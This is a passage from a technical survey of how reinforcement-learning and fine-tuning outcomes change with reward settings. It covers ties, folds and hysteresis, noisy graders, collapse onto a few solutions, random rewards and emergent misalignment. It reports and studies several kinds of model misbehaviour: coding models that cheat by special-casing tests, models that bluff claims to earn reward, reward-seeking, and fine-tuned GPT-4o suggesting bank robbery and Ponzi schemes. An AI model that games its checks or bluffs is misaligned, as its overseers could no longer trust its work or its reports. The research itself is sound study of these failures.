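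The weights computed for the 9B model also raised Hard accuracy on other models, by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights avoids recomputing the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs.

Wang and colleagues say that these changes were not small. About 5% of the training pairs received negative weights, which they handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Taken literally, the formula predicted changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves, so they used the derivative only for the direction of the change and chose its strength by trial and error. They also picked the target after trying several and seeing results on both benchmarks, so the gain on a fresh benchmark could be smaller.

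## Three kinds of abrupt change: ties, vanishing optima and steep slopes

Derivatives can predict how an optimum moves only while it moves smoothly. An abrupt change can have three causes, which look alike on a plot of behaviour against t:

- **A tie.** The global optimum switches from one choice to a distant one.
- **A fold.** The current choice is a local optimum, meaning that it beats its neighbours but not necessarily everything else, and at some t it stops being even that.
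- **A steep slope.** A single optimum moves continuously but very fast, as it can under a weak KL penalty.

The difference matters most to a developer who wants to undo the change. Going back to the old t and training for long enough restores the old behaviour if the change came from a tie or a steep slope, but may not if it came from a fold.

### A hill with two peaks

Suppose we choose x to maximize −x⁴/4 + x²/2 + tx. At t = 0 the graph has equal peaks at −1 and 1, with a valley between them at 0. Raising t lifts the right side and lowers the left, so the global optimum switches from the left peak to the right one as t passes 0.

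A hill-climber is an algorithm that repeatedly takes a small step uphill. Suppose it starts on the left peak and t rises slowly. The slope at x is −x³ + x + t, and a peak is a point where the slope is zero and the curvature, 1 − 3x², is negative. As t rises, the left peak drifts right until its curvature reaches zero at x = −1/√3, about −0.58, when t = 2/(3√3), about 0.385. There the peak merges with the valley and both disappear, which is the fold. The hill-climber then moves all the way to the only remaining peak, at about x = 1.15. Just before the fold, its score was 0.75 below the best available.

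If we lower t again, the hill-climber stays on the right peak until t is about −0.385.

| t | Global optimum | Hill-climber, t rising | Hill-climber, t falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1 and 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

This is **hysteresis**, which means that the outcome depends on the parameter's past values as well as its present value. Here it occurs at every t between −0.385 and 0.385.

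A peak's local sensitivity, 1/(3x² − 1), rises before a fold, which gives some warning. For the left peak, it is 0.5 at t = 0, about 5 at t = 0.38, and infinite at the fold. It gives no warning of the tie at t = 0, because the left peak is about as sensitive there as at nearby values of t.

Just past the fold, the objective is still almost flat where the peak used to be. With steps of 0.01 times the slope, a hill-climber that starts at −1 needs about 3,100 steps to reach 0 when t is 0.39, but only about 500 when t is 0.5. Using short runs to locate the fold would therefore overestimate the value of t at which it occurs.

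### How far training resembles hill-climbing

Gradient training also moves in small steps from its current position. Because reinforcement learning scores only the model's own outputs, it can't compare the current policy with a distant one that the model never tries. The resemblance isn't perfect, because random sampling and large steps can carry a model across a shallow valley. A network also has billions of directions to move in, and a peak along one may not be a peak along the others.

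The KL-regularized objective is strictly concave in the policy, so it has only one peak. If the network could represent every policy, this objective would have no folds. A second peak must have another source, such as weights shared across prompts or limits on which policies the network can represent.

Developers also usually start each run from the same reference model instead of the last model they trained. A hill-climber that always starts at −0.3 goes to the left peak when t is below 0.273 and to the right peak when t is above it. A sweep of such runs would show a jump at 0.273, which is neither the tie nor the fold. It would show no hysteresis, because no run begins where another ended. The jump would move if the developer changed the starting model.

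### The economists' warning

Economists encountered this problem in studying moral hazard, in which an employer sees a worker's output but not the worker's effort. The employer wants the best contract, given that the worker will choose whatever effort they prefer under it. The usual shortcut, the first-order approach, requires only that the worker's utility have zero slope at the intended effort. James Mirrlees showed in a paper circulated in 1975 that this shortcut can fail, because a point of zero slope may be a local maximum lower than the global one, or even a minimum.

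*A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) gives an example in the style of Mirrlees. The employer chooses a number z, and the worker chooses an action a between −2 and 2. The worker's utility is −za − (a² − 1)², and the employer's is za − 2a². With t = −z/4, the worker's utility is four times the double-peaked function above, plus a constant.

The first-order approach gives z = 1.5 and a = 0.5 as one solution, which would give the employer a utility of 0.25. But a = 0.5 is a local minimum of the worker's utility. The worker's best response to z = 1.5 is about −1.15, which leaves the employer with −4.38. The employer's true optimum is z = 0, where the worker is indifferent between −1 and 1, and it yields −2. Any other z makes the worker choose an action below −1 or above 1, which is worse for the employer.

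Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, calls the approach generally invalid and gives two conditions that together make it valid:

- **Monotone likelihood ratio.** Higher output is stronger evidence of higher effort.
- **Convexity of the distribution function.** For any level of output, each extra unit of effort reduces the chance of falling short by no more than the last unit did.

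The first condition ensures that pay never falls as output rises. Such a contract amounts to a series of small bonuses, one for passing each level of output. The second condition makes the value of each bonus to the worker concave in effort. If the cost of effort is convex, the worker's whole objective is then concave, so a point of zero slope is the global optimum.

These conditions are demanding. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, point out that the conditions rule out normally distributed output. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, notes that they don't work when the employer can observe more than one relevant measure, as graders of language models often do.

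The first-order approach can still succeed when the conditions fail. In one of Azevedo and Wolff's examples, a company owner hires a manager whose output varies around their effort with a standard deviation of $20,000. If the manager has no better alternative, the optimal contract pays nothing for output below $113,100 and leaves the manager indifferent between an effort of $177,200 and almost none. If the owner must offer the manager a deal worth at least about $600, the first-order approach gives the right contract. Azevedo and Wolff prove that, under conditions that include the monotone likelihood ratio, the approach is valid whenever the worker's alternatives are good enough.

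A developer who uses the current model's derivatives to design a reward takes the same risk. To avoid it, Mirrlees added "no-jump" constraints, which require the intended action to score at least as well as each rival peak. For the coding model, the developer could do the equivalent by writing some cheating solutions by hand and checking that they score lower than honest ones under the new reward.

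### Learning from a grader that makes mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a threshold in how language models learn from an unreliable grader. Let TPR be the share of correct answers the grader passes, and FPR the share of wrong answers it passes. Their difference, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance.

A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so correct answers lead by J. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, divides this lead by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If p is the model's probability of answering wrongly and η is the learning rate, then with no KL penalty

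dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where t is, for once, training time. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the gradient, and the other from converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability. Everything except J is positive, so **wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if J is below 0.** Above the threshold, a less accurate grader slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, which is what Rad and colleagues mean by "rate, not fate".

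This threshold is a tie, because every policy has the same expected reward at J = 0. The expected reward is TPR − J·p, which is linear in p, so the best p switches from 0 to 1 as J falls below 0. No intermediate p gives a lower expected reward than both extremes. A KL penalty smooths the switch, as it did for the coding model. If a model starts with 87% wrong answers, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives 71% wrong answers at J = 0.1 and 95% at J = −0.1.

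Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped some of a test suite's verdicts and trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, with five runs for each setting. The original model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
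| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy changed in the predicted directions, but only one setting lies below the threshold, and accuracy fell more there than the theory predicts. Applied to average accuracy, the equation predicts an initial change between an eighth and a third as fast at J = −0.1 as at J = 0.3. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points at −0.1 and rose by only 1.8 to 3.2 points at 0.3. As a possible reason, Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the length limit and so fail automatically, which would lower J further. The runs also ended before accuracy levelled off, so they don't show that noisy graders lead to the same final accuracy.

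Two later studies found no abrupt change above the threshold. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested a grid of 25 combinations of error rates. The best test score reached during training declined gradually as J fell, from 0.892 at J = 0.9 to 0.851 at J = 0.2 and 0.781 at J = 0. But all the runs used the same seed, and a best score can't reveal a later collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used the natural errors of weak test suites instead of random flips. As the theory predicts for J above 0, wrong answers that passed did not become more common in any of three model families. But their share clearly declined in only one family, and it stayed flat in the other two even when the researchers doubled the length of training.

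The threshold assumes that a grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and real graders can violate this assumption. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders, explains that J sums up the errors only when the assumption holds. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones, except that it always passes code that special-cases the tests. If the model rarely cheats this way at first, the measured J is nearly 0.9, but cheating still earns more reward than honest work, so the relevant tie is between honest work and the most rewarding kind of wrong answer.

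### Thresholds and path dependence in other sweeps

*Honesty Is a Race* reports a finer sweep around a known tie. A language model with 3 billion weights had to determine whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Claiming that it follows earned b, even without a proof. Showing that it doesn't follow earned r only if a checker accepted the model's work, which happened with probability p = 0.77 before training. When the statement doesn't follow, claiming that it does is a bluff, and bluffing and honest work tie in expected reward at pr/b = 1.

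Each run started from the same model. With pr/b at 0.80, both runs ended in bluffing. At 0.93, one of two runs ended mostly honest. At 0.95, all four did, after falling to between 6% and 48% honest. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in bluffing.

The switch came slightly below 1 because the model improved with practice. At 0.95, its success rate rose to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers rewarded honest work at random, with the same average reward but no extra reward for improving, all nine runs below 1 ended in bluffing.

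This feedback can make the outcome depend on history, because a model that keeps trying gets better, which makes trying more rewarding. On a harder version of the task, the researchers first trained a model with a reward given only for valid work, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then trained it at a pr/b of 0.92, calculated from the original success rate, and it ended 78 to 82% honest. Models trained at that ratio from the start ended 20 to 47% honest, but they were still slowly recovering after 160 steps, so the two groups might eventually have become equally honest.

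Very slow training can look like hysteresis. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) penalized wrong answers and let models decline to answer. Within ten steps, a model with 1.5 billion weights had almost stopped answering questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. As noted earlier, training changes a model slowly when it rarely answers. In one run, a model with 7 billion weights stayed in this state for about 6,000 steps before it started answering again. If the researchers had stopped that run at step 5,000, the collapse would have looked permanent.

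*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a sharp transition and hysteresis in DPO, based on training three 7-billion-weight models at 13 values of β. In Mistral-7B, the average score on three logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at every other value, including 0.009. But the highest score was 0.16, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.13 at β = 0.006, so chance could explain the changes of sign. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly as β varied.

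To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B at β = 0.01 for 200 steps and compared it with a model trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the logic score averaged 0.29 for the first model and −0.12 for the second. The second model had twice as much training, which could account for the difference. Training the first model at 0.01 for 400 steps would have been a fairer comparison.

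### Telling the kinds apart

The table shows what to expect if every run continues until the model stops changing.

| Test | Tie | Fold | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps in t | The jump remains | The jump remains | Intermediate values appear |
| Approaching from both sides | Same switching point | Different switching points | Same curve |
| Stronger KL penalty | The jump becomes a slope | The switching points move closer and may merge | The slope becomes gentler |
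| More seeds | Runs disagree only very close to the tie | Runs may form two groups | Runs stay in one group |

Telling the three kinds of abrupt change apart requires testing more than two settings. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 1, a model went from never declining to answer one hard puzzle to declining 70.3% of the time, which could reflect any of the three. Under a KL penalty, the coding model's transition is about 4.4β wide, so at β = 0.001 the steps in t must be well below 0.004 to resolve it.

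Plotting the log-odds of the behaviour instead of its probability helps, because for the KL-regularized policy the log of the ratio of cheating to honest work is a straight line in t with slope −1/β, however sudden the change in probability looks. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related effect during training, in which a probability jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 in one step after nine steps of almost no change. The paper attributes the jump to the steep part of the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities.

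Averages over prompts can also hide jumps. Suppose cheating always earns 0.90 − t, and honest work earns between 0.40 and 0.80, spread evenly across tasks. Each task has its own tie, between t = 0.10 and t = 0.50. Without a KL penalty, the best policy switches abruptly on every task, but the average cheating rate falls in a straight line.

**Retraining from both sides.** The developer trains one model at a low t and another at a high t, then continues training both at the same value in between. Both models need the same total amount of training. If they still differ, the developer should train them for longer. The gap will shrink if it comes from slow training, but not if it comes from two separate peaks.

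**Varying β.** In the double-peaked example, subtracting cx²/2 penalizes moving away from 0. With c = 0.75, the folds move from ±0.385 to ±0.048. With c above 1, there is only one peak, so the hysteresis disappears and a steep slope remains. At c = 1.1, the slope at t = 0 is 10. If the width of a trained model's transition grows in proportion to β, the transition is probably a tie that the KL penalty has smoothed. If the width doesn't change with β, the transition has another cause.

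The developer should plot the result for every training seed, because an average cheating rate of 50% could mean that every model cheats half the time or that half the models always cheat and the rest never do. If one run in ten ends differently from the rest, a sample of five runs will miss the rarer outcome 59% of the time.

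## Which of several equally good solutions training finds

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a model that always boxes its answers and one that boxes them only on request earned the same reward, so knowing the objective wasn't enough to predict which one training would produce. A prediction also requires knowing the selection, the rule that picks one member of the optimal set. In training, this rule is implicit and results from the starting model, the algorithm, the random order of the data and when training stops.

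### Who breaks the tie

Economists and optimization researchers face the same ambiguity in two-level problems, where a designer moves first and a follower then picks a best response. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the designer's result depends on which one the follower picks. The optimistic version of the problem assumes the follower picks whichever of these is best for the designer, and the pessimistic version assumes the follower picks the worst.

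Suppose developers choose the penalty t for special-casing the tests. As before, they value an honest attempt at 0.60 and cheating at 0, but enforcing the penalty subtracts 0.1t from that value. In the optimistic version, the coding model is honest at the tie, so the best penalty is 0.30, which is worth 0.57. In the pessimistic version, the model cheats at the tie, so a penalty of 0.30 is worth −0.03. A penalty of 0.31 is worth 0.569 and one of 0.301 is worth 0.5699. No penalty is best, because for any penalty above 0.30, a smaller one that is still above 0.30 does better.

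Economists usually choose the optimistic version because the designer can break the tie with almost no loss. Here, moving from 0.30 to 0.301 means a loss of 0.0001. But this works only if the grader can distinguish the tied choices. Chang and colleagues' two kinds of model behaved the same way on the box prompts, so no bonus on those prompts could have separated them.

As the KL penalty approaches zero, the coding model at t = 0.30 keeps the reference model's ratio of 14 honest attempts to each case of cheating, so training fits neither version. This mix is worth 0.53 to the developers, and a different starting model would give a different value.

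### The pull of the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this preference for the starting model doesn't require a KL penalty. When a model learns from its own outputs, training can only reinforce what the model already produces. They prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradient methods (which include GRPO) converge to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. That policy is the filtered model described earlier. The proof assumes that the available policies form a convex set, which a real network's policies generally don't.

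One test of the idea used a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. The network was then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different labellings were perfect. Supervised training on an arbitrary valid labelling made the network forget more about clothing than reinforcement learning did. The KL divergence on the digit task predicted the forgetting (R² = 0.96) much better than the size of the change in the weights did (0.34 to 0.58). The fit was weaker for language models (0.71).

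When Shenfeld and colleagues computed the valid labelling closest to the original network and used it for supervised training, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how close the solution is to the original network, and training a network on its own outputs is one way to keep it close. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this. In its experiments, supervised training on outputs from the initial model alone wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but refreshing the outputs at every epoch, or pass through the data, reduced it substantially.

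### How one of two equal answers wins

Staying close to the starting model should preserve the ratio between equally good answers. But ordinary gradient training tends to widen that ratio, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed in January. Give each output its own adjustable score, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two outputs. Let a₁ and a₂ be their advantages, here meaning reward minus the current average reward. Then

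rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

If the two outputs earn the same reward, this is (p₁ − p₂)a. As long as the model still makes mistakes, a correct answer earns more than the average reward, so a is positive. **The more common answer then becomes more likely relative to the rarer one**, because it comes up more often and so training reinforces it more often.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, another 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Solving the equations gives these ratios:

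| Accuracy | Ratio of the first correct answer to the second |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 43 |

The filtered model would keep the ratio at 2. The proof in *RL's Razor* treats training as a series of complete refits to the model's own successful outputs, but a gradient step is not a complete refit. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and describe the ratio as growing exponentially. With equal rewards, the ratio grows more slowly than that, because the advantage shrinks to zero as mistakes disappear. In the table, cutting the error rate tenfold only about triples the ratio.

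Other algorithms can reach different solutions. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds that a class of algorithms that estimate values alongside the policy tends towards optimal policies with more varied actions, although the theory covers only simple linear models.

Chance also affects which solution training finds. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO does not restore the mix of tied correct answers after a random disturbance. Each batch contains slightly more of one answer than another, so the mix drifts until one or a few answers take over, much as genetic drift can eliminate a harmless gene from a small population. Rad and colleagues calculate that these fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of outputs sampled per prompt, so groups of 64 fluctuate half as much as groups of 16. In a simulation with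 three correct tokens, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO settled on one of them even when all three started equally likely. The other two became too rare to appear in a batch, so training could no longer reinforce them. This may be why GX-Chen and colleagues' models nearly always ended up producing only 1s or only 2s, although either answer earned full reward.

Sinha and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles with many valid answers and measured what share of those answers the trained model could produce. They compared GRPO with a version that divides each output's reward by how often that output appears in the group, which cancels the advantage common outputs have.

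| Type of puzzle | GRPO | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The correction changes the objective as well as which solution training selects, because the trained policy now gives each output a probability proportional to its reward. That suits pass-or-fail graders. But at a penalty of 0.40, the coding model's three options earn 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, so it would cheat 36% of the time.

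In October, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argued in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that collapse can eventually destroy accuracy too. They define a strategy as a group of outputs that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, which in practice roughly matches a method of solving a problem. They prove that, with a small learning rate and long outputs, GRPO and two related algorithms will very probably concentrate on one strategy per problem. They also prove that good accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies, so accuracy must eventually fall if training keeps removing them.

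In their experiments, accuracy on competition problems rose and then dropped abruptly under five standard training recipes, two of which included a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Their remedy prompts the model with several methods for each problem and penalizes unequal growth among them. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe. The gain is only 16 correct answers out of 120, but Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from another family, also improved, from 25.0% to 33.3%. Prompting with several methods without the penalty helped little or not at all.

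### Stopping early

The same dynamics can move a model away from the optimal policy for a long time. At a penalty of 0.20, cheating earns the coding model 0.70 and an honest attempt earns 0.60, so the optimal policy always cheats. The reference model's average reward is 0.53. Cheating beats this average by 0.17 and honesty beats it by 0.07, but the model is honest 14 times as often as it cheats, so honesty receives the stronger push (0.049 against 0.0085). If training follows the gradient exactly, with no KL penalty, honest attempts rise to about 95% and cheating falls to about 3% before the trend reverses. Cheating takes several times as much training to reach 50% as it takes to reach this reversal.

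A developer who stopped training at the peak would have an honest model and might conclude that a penalty of 0.20 was enough. Training longer with the same reward would produce a model that cheats.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can make the best response exponentially rare while the expected reward rises steadily, and then need exponentially many steps to recover. In the paper's example, this happens even though the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six and training uses exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow the optimum also allows the collapse. The proposed remedy is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues built the example to prove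 that the collapse can happen, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Stopping training early can also preserve variety in a model's solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that even in the first pass through the data, most updates concern problems that the model has already solved at least once in eight attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on such a problem can barely raise that chance, but it continues to concentrate the policy on a few solutions.

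### Rewards that carry no information

If a grader assigns rewards at random, every policy earns the same on average, so every policy is optimal and we can't use the objective to predict anything about the trained model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that random rewards could make a model much better at mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

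Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by about a fifth in one round of updates. A token at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% never can. Shao and colleagues suggest that the limit therefore favours what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code, a habit that helps it.
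- **Memorized answers.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.
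- **Model strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. Stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident, and training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that none of these is the whole explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorized. They trained two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on the same outputs with the same random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

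| Source of the outputs | Model trained | Initial accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Both checkpoints learned from the same outputs and rewards, so output quality can't explain why the later one gained more. The gain also depended on the prompt. A later checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% after training on random tokens with a mathematics instruction, but never exceeded 23% with random tokens alone. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can draw out abilities that a model already has but seldom uses.

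Looking only at the best runs exaggerates the effect of random rewards, because choosing those runs requires the correct answers, which the rewards don't use. Across twelve later checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

All of this is consistent with the revealed-preference inequality, which holds trivially when every policy earns the same reward. But it shows that behaviour also depends on the starting model, the prompts and the algorithm, which determine it entirely when the objective is flat. Before crediting a new reward with an improvement, a developer should therefore check how much the same model improves under random rewards.

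### Do responses repeat?

At the checkpoint where random rewards produced the largest average gain, four of Mao and colleagues' eight runs finished with accuracies between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%, so hardly any run gained close to the average of 26.8 points. Correct rewards raised accuracy far more reliably. Starting from the final pre-training checkpoint, where accuracy was 2.5%, all four runs with correct rewards finished between 61.5% and 90.5%, which is still a wide range for runs that differed only in their random seed.

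Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether a single checkpoint responds the same way twice to the same change in training. Truong used a small network learning to add numbers modulo 97, and tripled the weight decay, which shrinks the weights, for 200 steps. Each of 114 checkpoints was trained further in three pairs of runs, one run with the change and one without, with new random batches for each pair. Truong then measured the difference in test loss within each pair.

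After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variation in response, and the random batches for 7%. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. So a checkpoint has a repeatable short-term response, but random variation gradually obscures it.

Truong then tried to predict the response from 15 measurements of the network's weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly. Across runs, using them to find a checkpoint with a similar response seemed to improve the match by 16%, but 30% of the tests with shuffled measurements did at least as well. So a developer can't safely assume that two models from different runs will respond alike just because their measurements are similar. The experiment used one tiny network and changed the training procedure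 rather than the reward, so responses in language models may be either more repeatable or less.

### When training favours reasoning about reward

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models a tie between two ways of earning high reward. A model can rely on habits suited to each task, or it can reason about what the grader will reward and then do that. The essay calls a model that habitually does the second a reward-seeker. Both approaches can earn the maximum reward in training, so the objective doesn't determine which one the model learns. This matters for safety because the two approaches may lead to different behaviour outside training.

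The toy model tracks, for each training environment, how often the AI model reasons about reward and how well it performs with and without that reasoning. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it gets more reward than acting from habit. Each skill improves with practice, so the more common approach also improves faster, other things being equal. Both skills eventually reach the same maximum, and then neither approach has an advantage. The outcome therefore depends on which approach has the advantage before then.

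In a single environment, training can settle on reward-seeking if it starts out more effective than the habits and they don't improve too quickly. This can also happen from an equal start if skill at reward-seeking improves much faster. With many environments, the outcome depends on how well progress in one carries over to the others. A habit that works for one kind of coding task may be useless in another, while skill at working out what a grader wants may help in both, in which case more varied training favours reward-seeking.

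This produces a transition boundary. For any initial probability of reasoning about reward, there is a critical number of environments above which reward-seeking dominates after training. The lower that probability, the more environments it takes. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the boundary is nearly a straight line, which means that it follows a power law. If making such reasoning ten times rarer doubled the critical number, for example, making it a hundred times rarer would quadruple it. **A low initial probability is therefore no guarantee against reward-seeking if training is diverse enough.**

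The essay's simulations gave similar results when the environments differed in difficulty and in similarity to one another. But the simulations assumed that reward-seeking performs better on average and that it carries over at least as well as the habits, and the results depend mostly on these two assumptions. The model also assumes that every output either reasons about reward or doesn't, that practising one approach never improves the other, and that training covers all the environments at once and continues until the skills level off.

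Readers of the essay raised two further problems. First, the model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. Including this difficulty would favour reward-seeking if that one skill could replace many separate habits, but not if reasoning about reward depended on having those habits anyway. Second, skills such as arithmetic also carry over widely without involving any reasoning about reward, so how widely a skill carries over doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from habit. The essay presents its result as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by fine-tuning language models so that reasoning about reward gives them a known advantage, then training them on different numbers of environments to see whether the boundary appears.

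## Behaviour on inputs the training objective does not cover

Reward-seeking and habit may lead to different behaviour only on inputs that training never included, where the comparison between a trained model and an optimum is weakest. All behaviours on those inputs score equally under the training objective, and no change to the reward can separate them, although a small bonus can often break a tie on the training inputs.

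### Why every behaviour ties

Let d(x) be the share of training inputs that are x. The training objective is an average over those inputs,

J(π) = Σ d(x) · E[r(x, y)],

where y is the policy's output for x. If d(x) is zero, the policy's behaviour at x drops out of the sum.

Berge's theorem and the revealed-preference inequality still hold, but they do not restrict behaviour at x, an input that training does not cover. Every possible behaviour at x is optimal for every value of t, and the inequality weights each change in behaviour by how often the input occurs in training, which is zero for x. If developers raised the penalty for cheating, the model could go from never cheating to always cheating on such inputs without violating either result.

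Rare inputs cause nearly the same problem as absent ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, inputs that make up 0.1% of training contribute at most 0.001 to the objective. A training run that ends within 0.005 of the optimum could have produced any behaviour on these inputs.

A KL penalty computed only on the training inputs doesn't determine how the model behaves on other inputs. If developers applied the penalty to those inputs too, the best unrestricted policy would keep the reference model's behaviour there. Without this wider penalty, training can change behaviour on other inputs substantially, because all inputs share the same weights. For example, training a model to write worse code can affect much more than its code, though many people would expect only the code to get worse.

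### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). This effect is called **emergent misalignment**.

Wang and colleagues tested how broadly fine-tuning on wrong answers leads to misaligned behaviour. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each field, then asked the copies 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. A grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

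Training on wrong answers in each field caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The same thing happened when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one field, such as car advice. A model that gave bad answers in that field and behaved well everywhere else would have earned just as much reward.

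### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the share that were incorrect. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. They warn that smaller shares could also be harmful, since other studies have changed models' behaviour with far less bad data.

In supervised fine-tuning, the best-fitting policy's share of wrong health answers matches the share in the data, so these thresholds don't come from ties in the objective. They must reflect how the network generalizes, and perhaps how the researchers measured misalignment. When only 5% of the data was bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but a feature inside the model that the researchers had linked to misbehaviour was already more active, so the model may have been changing gradually before the test could detect it.

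*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports different thresholds for GPT-4o. Moral behaviour declined noticeably only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal data was wrong, and mixtures of good and bad code had no effect. This evidence is weak because the paper's conclusion contradicts it, describing a dramatic loss of safety with 10% wrong data. Still, the figures give developers no reason to rely on a single safe share of wrong data.

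### Why the change spreads

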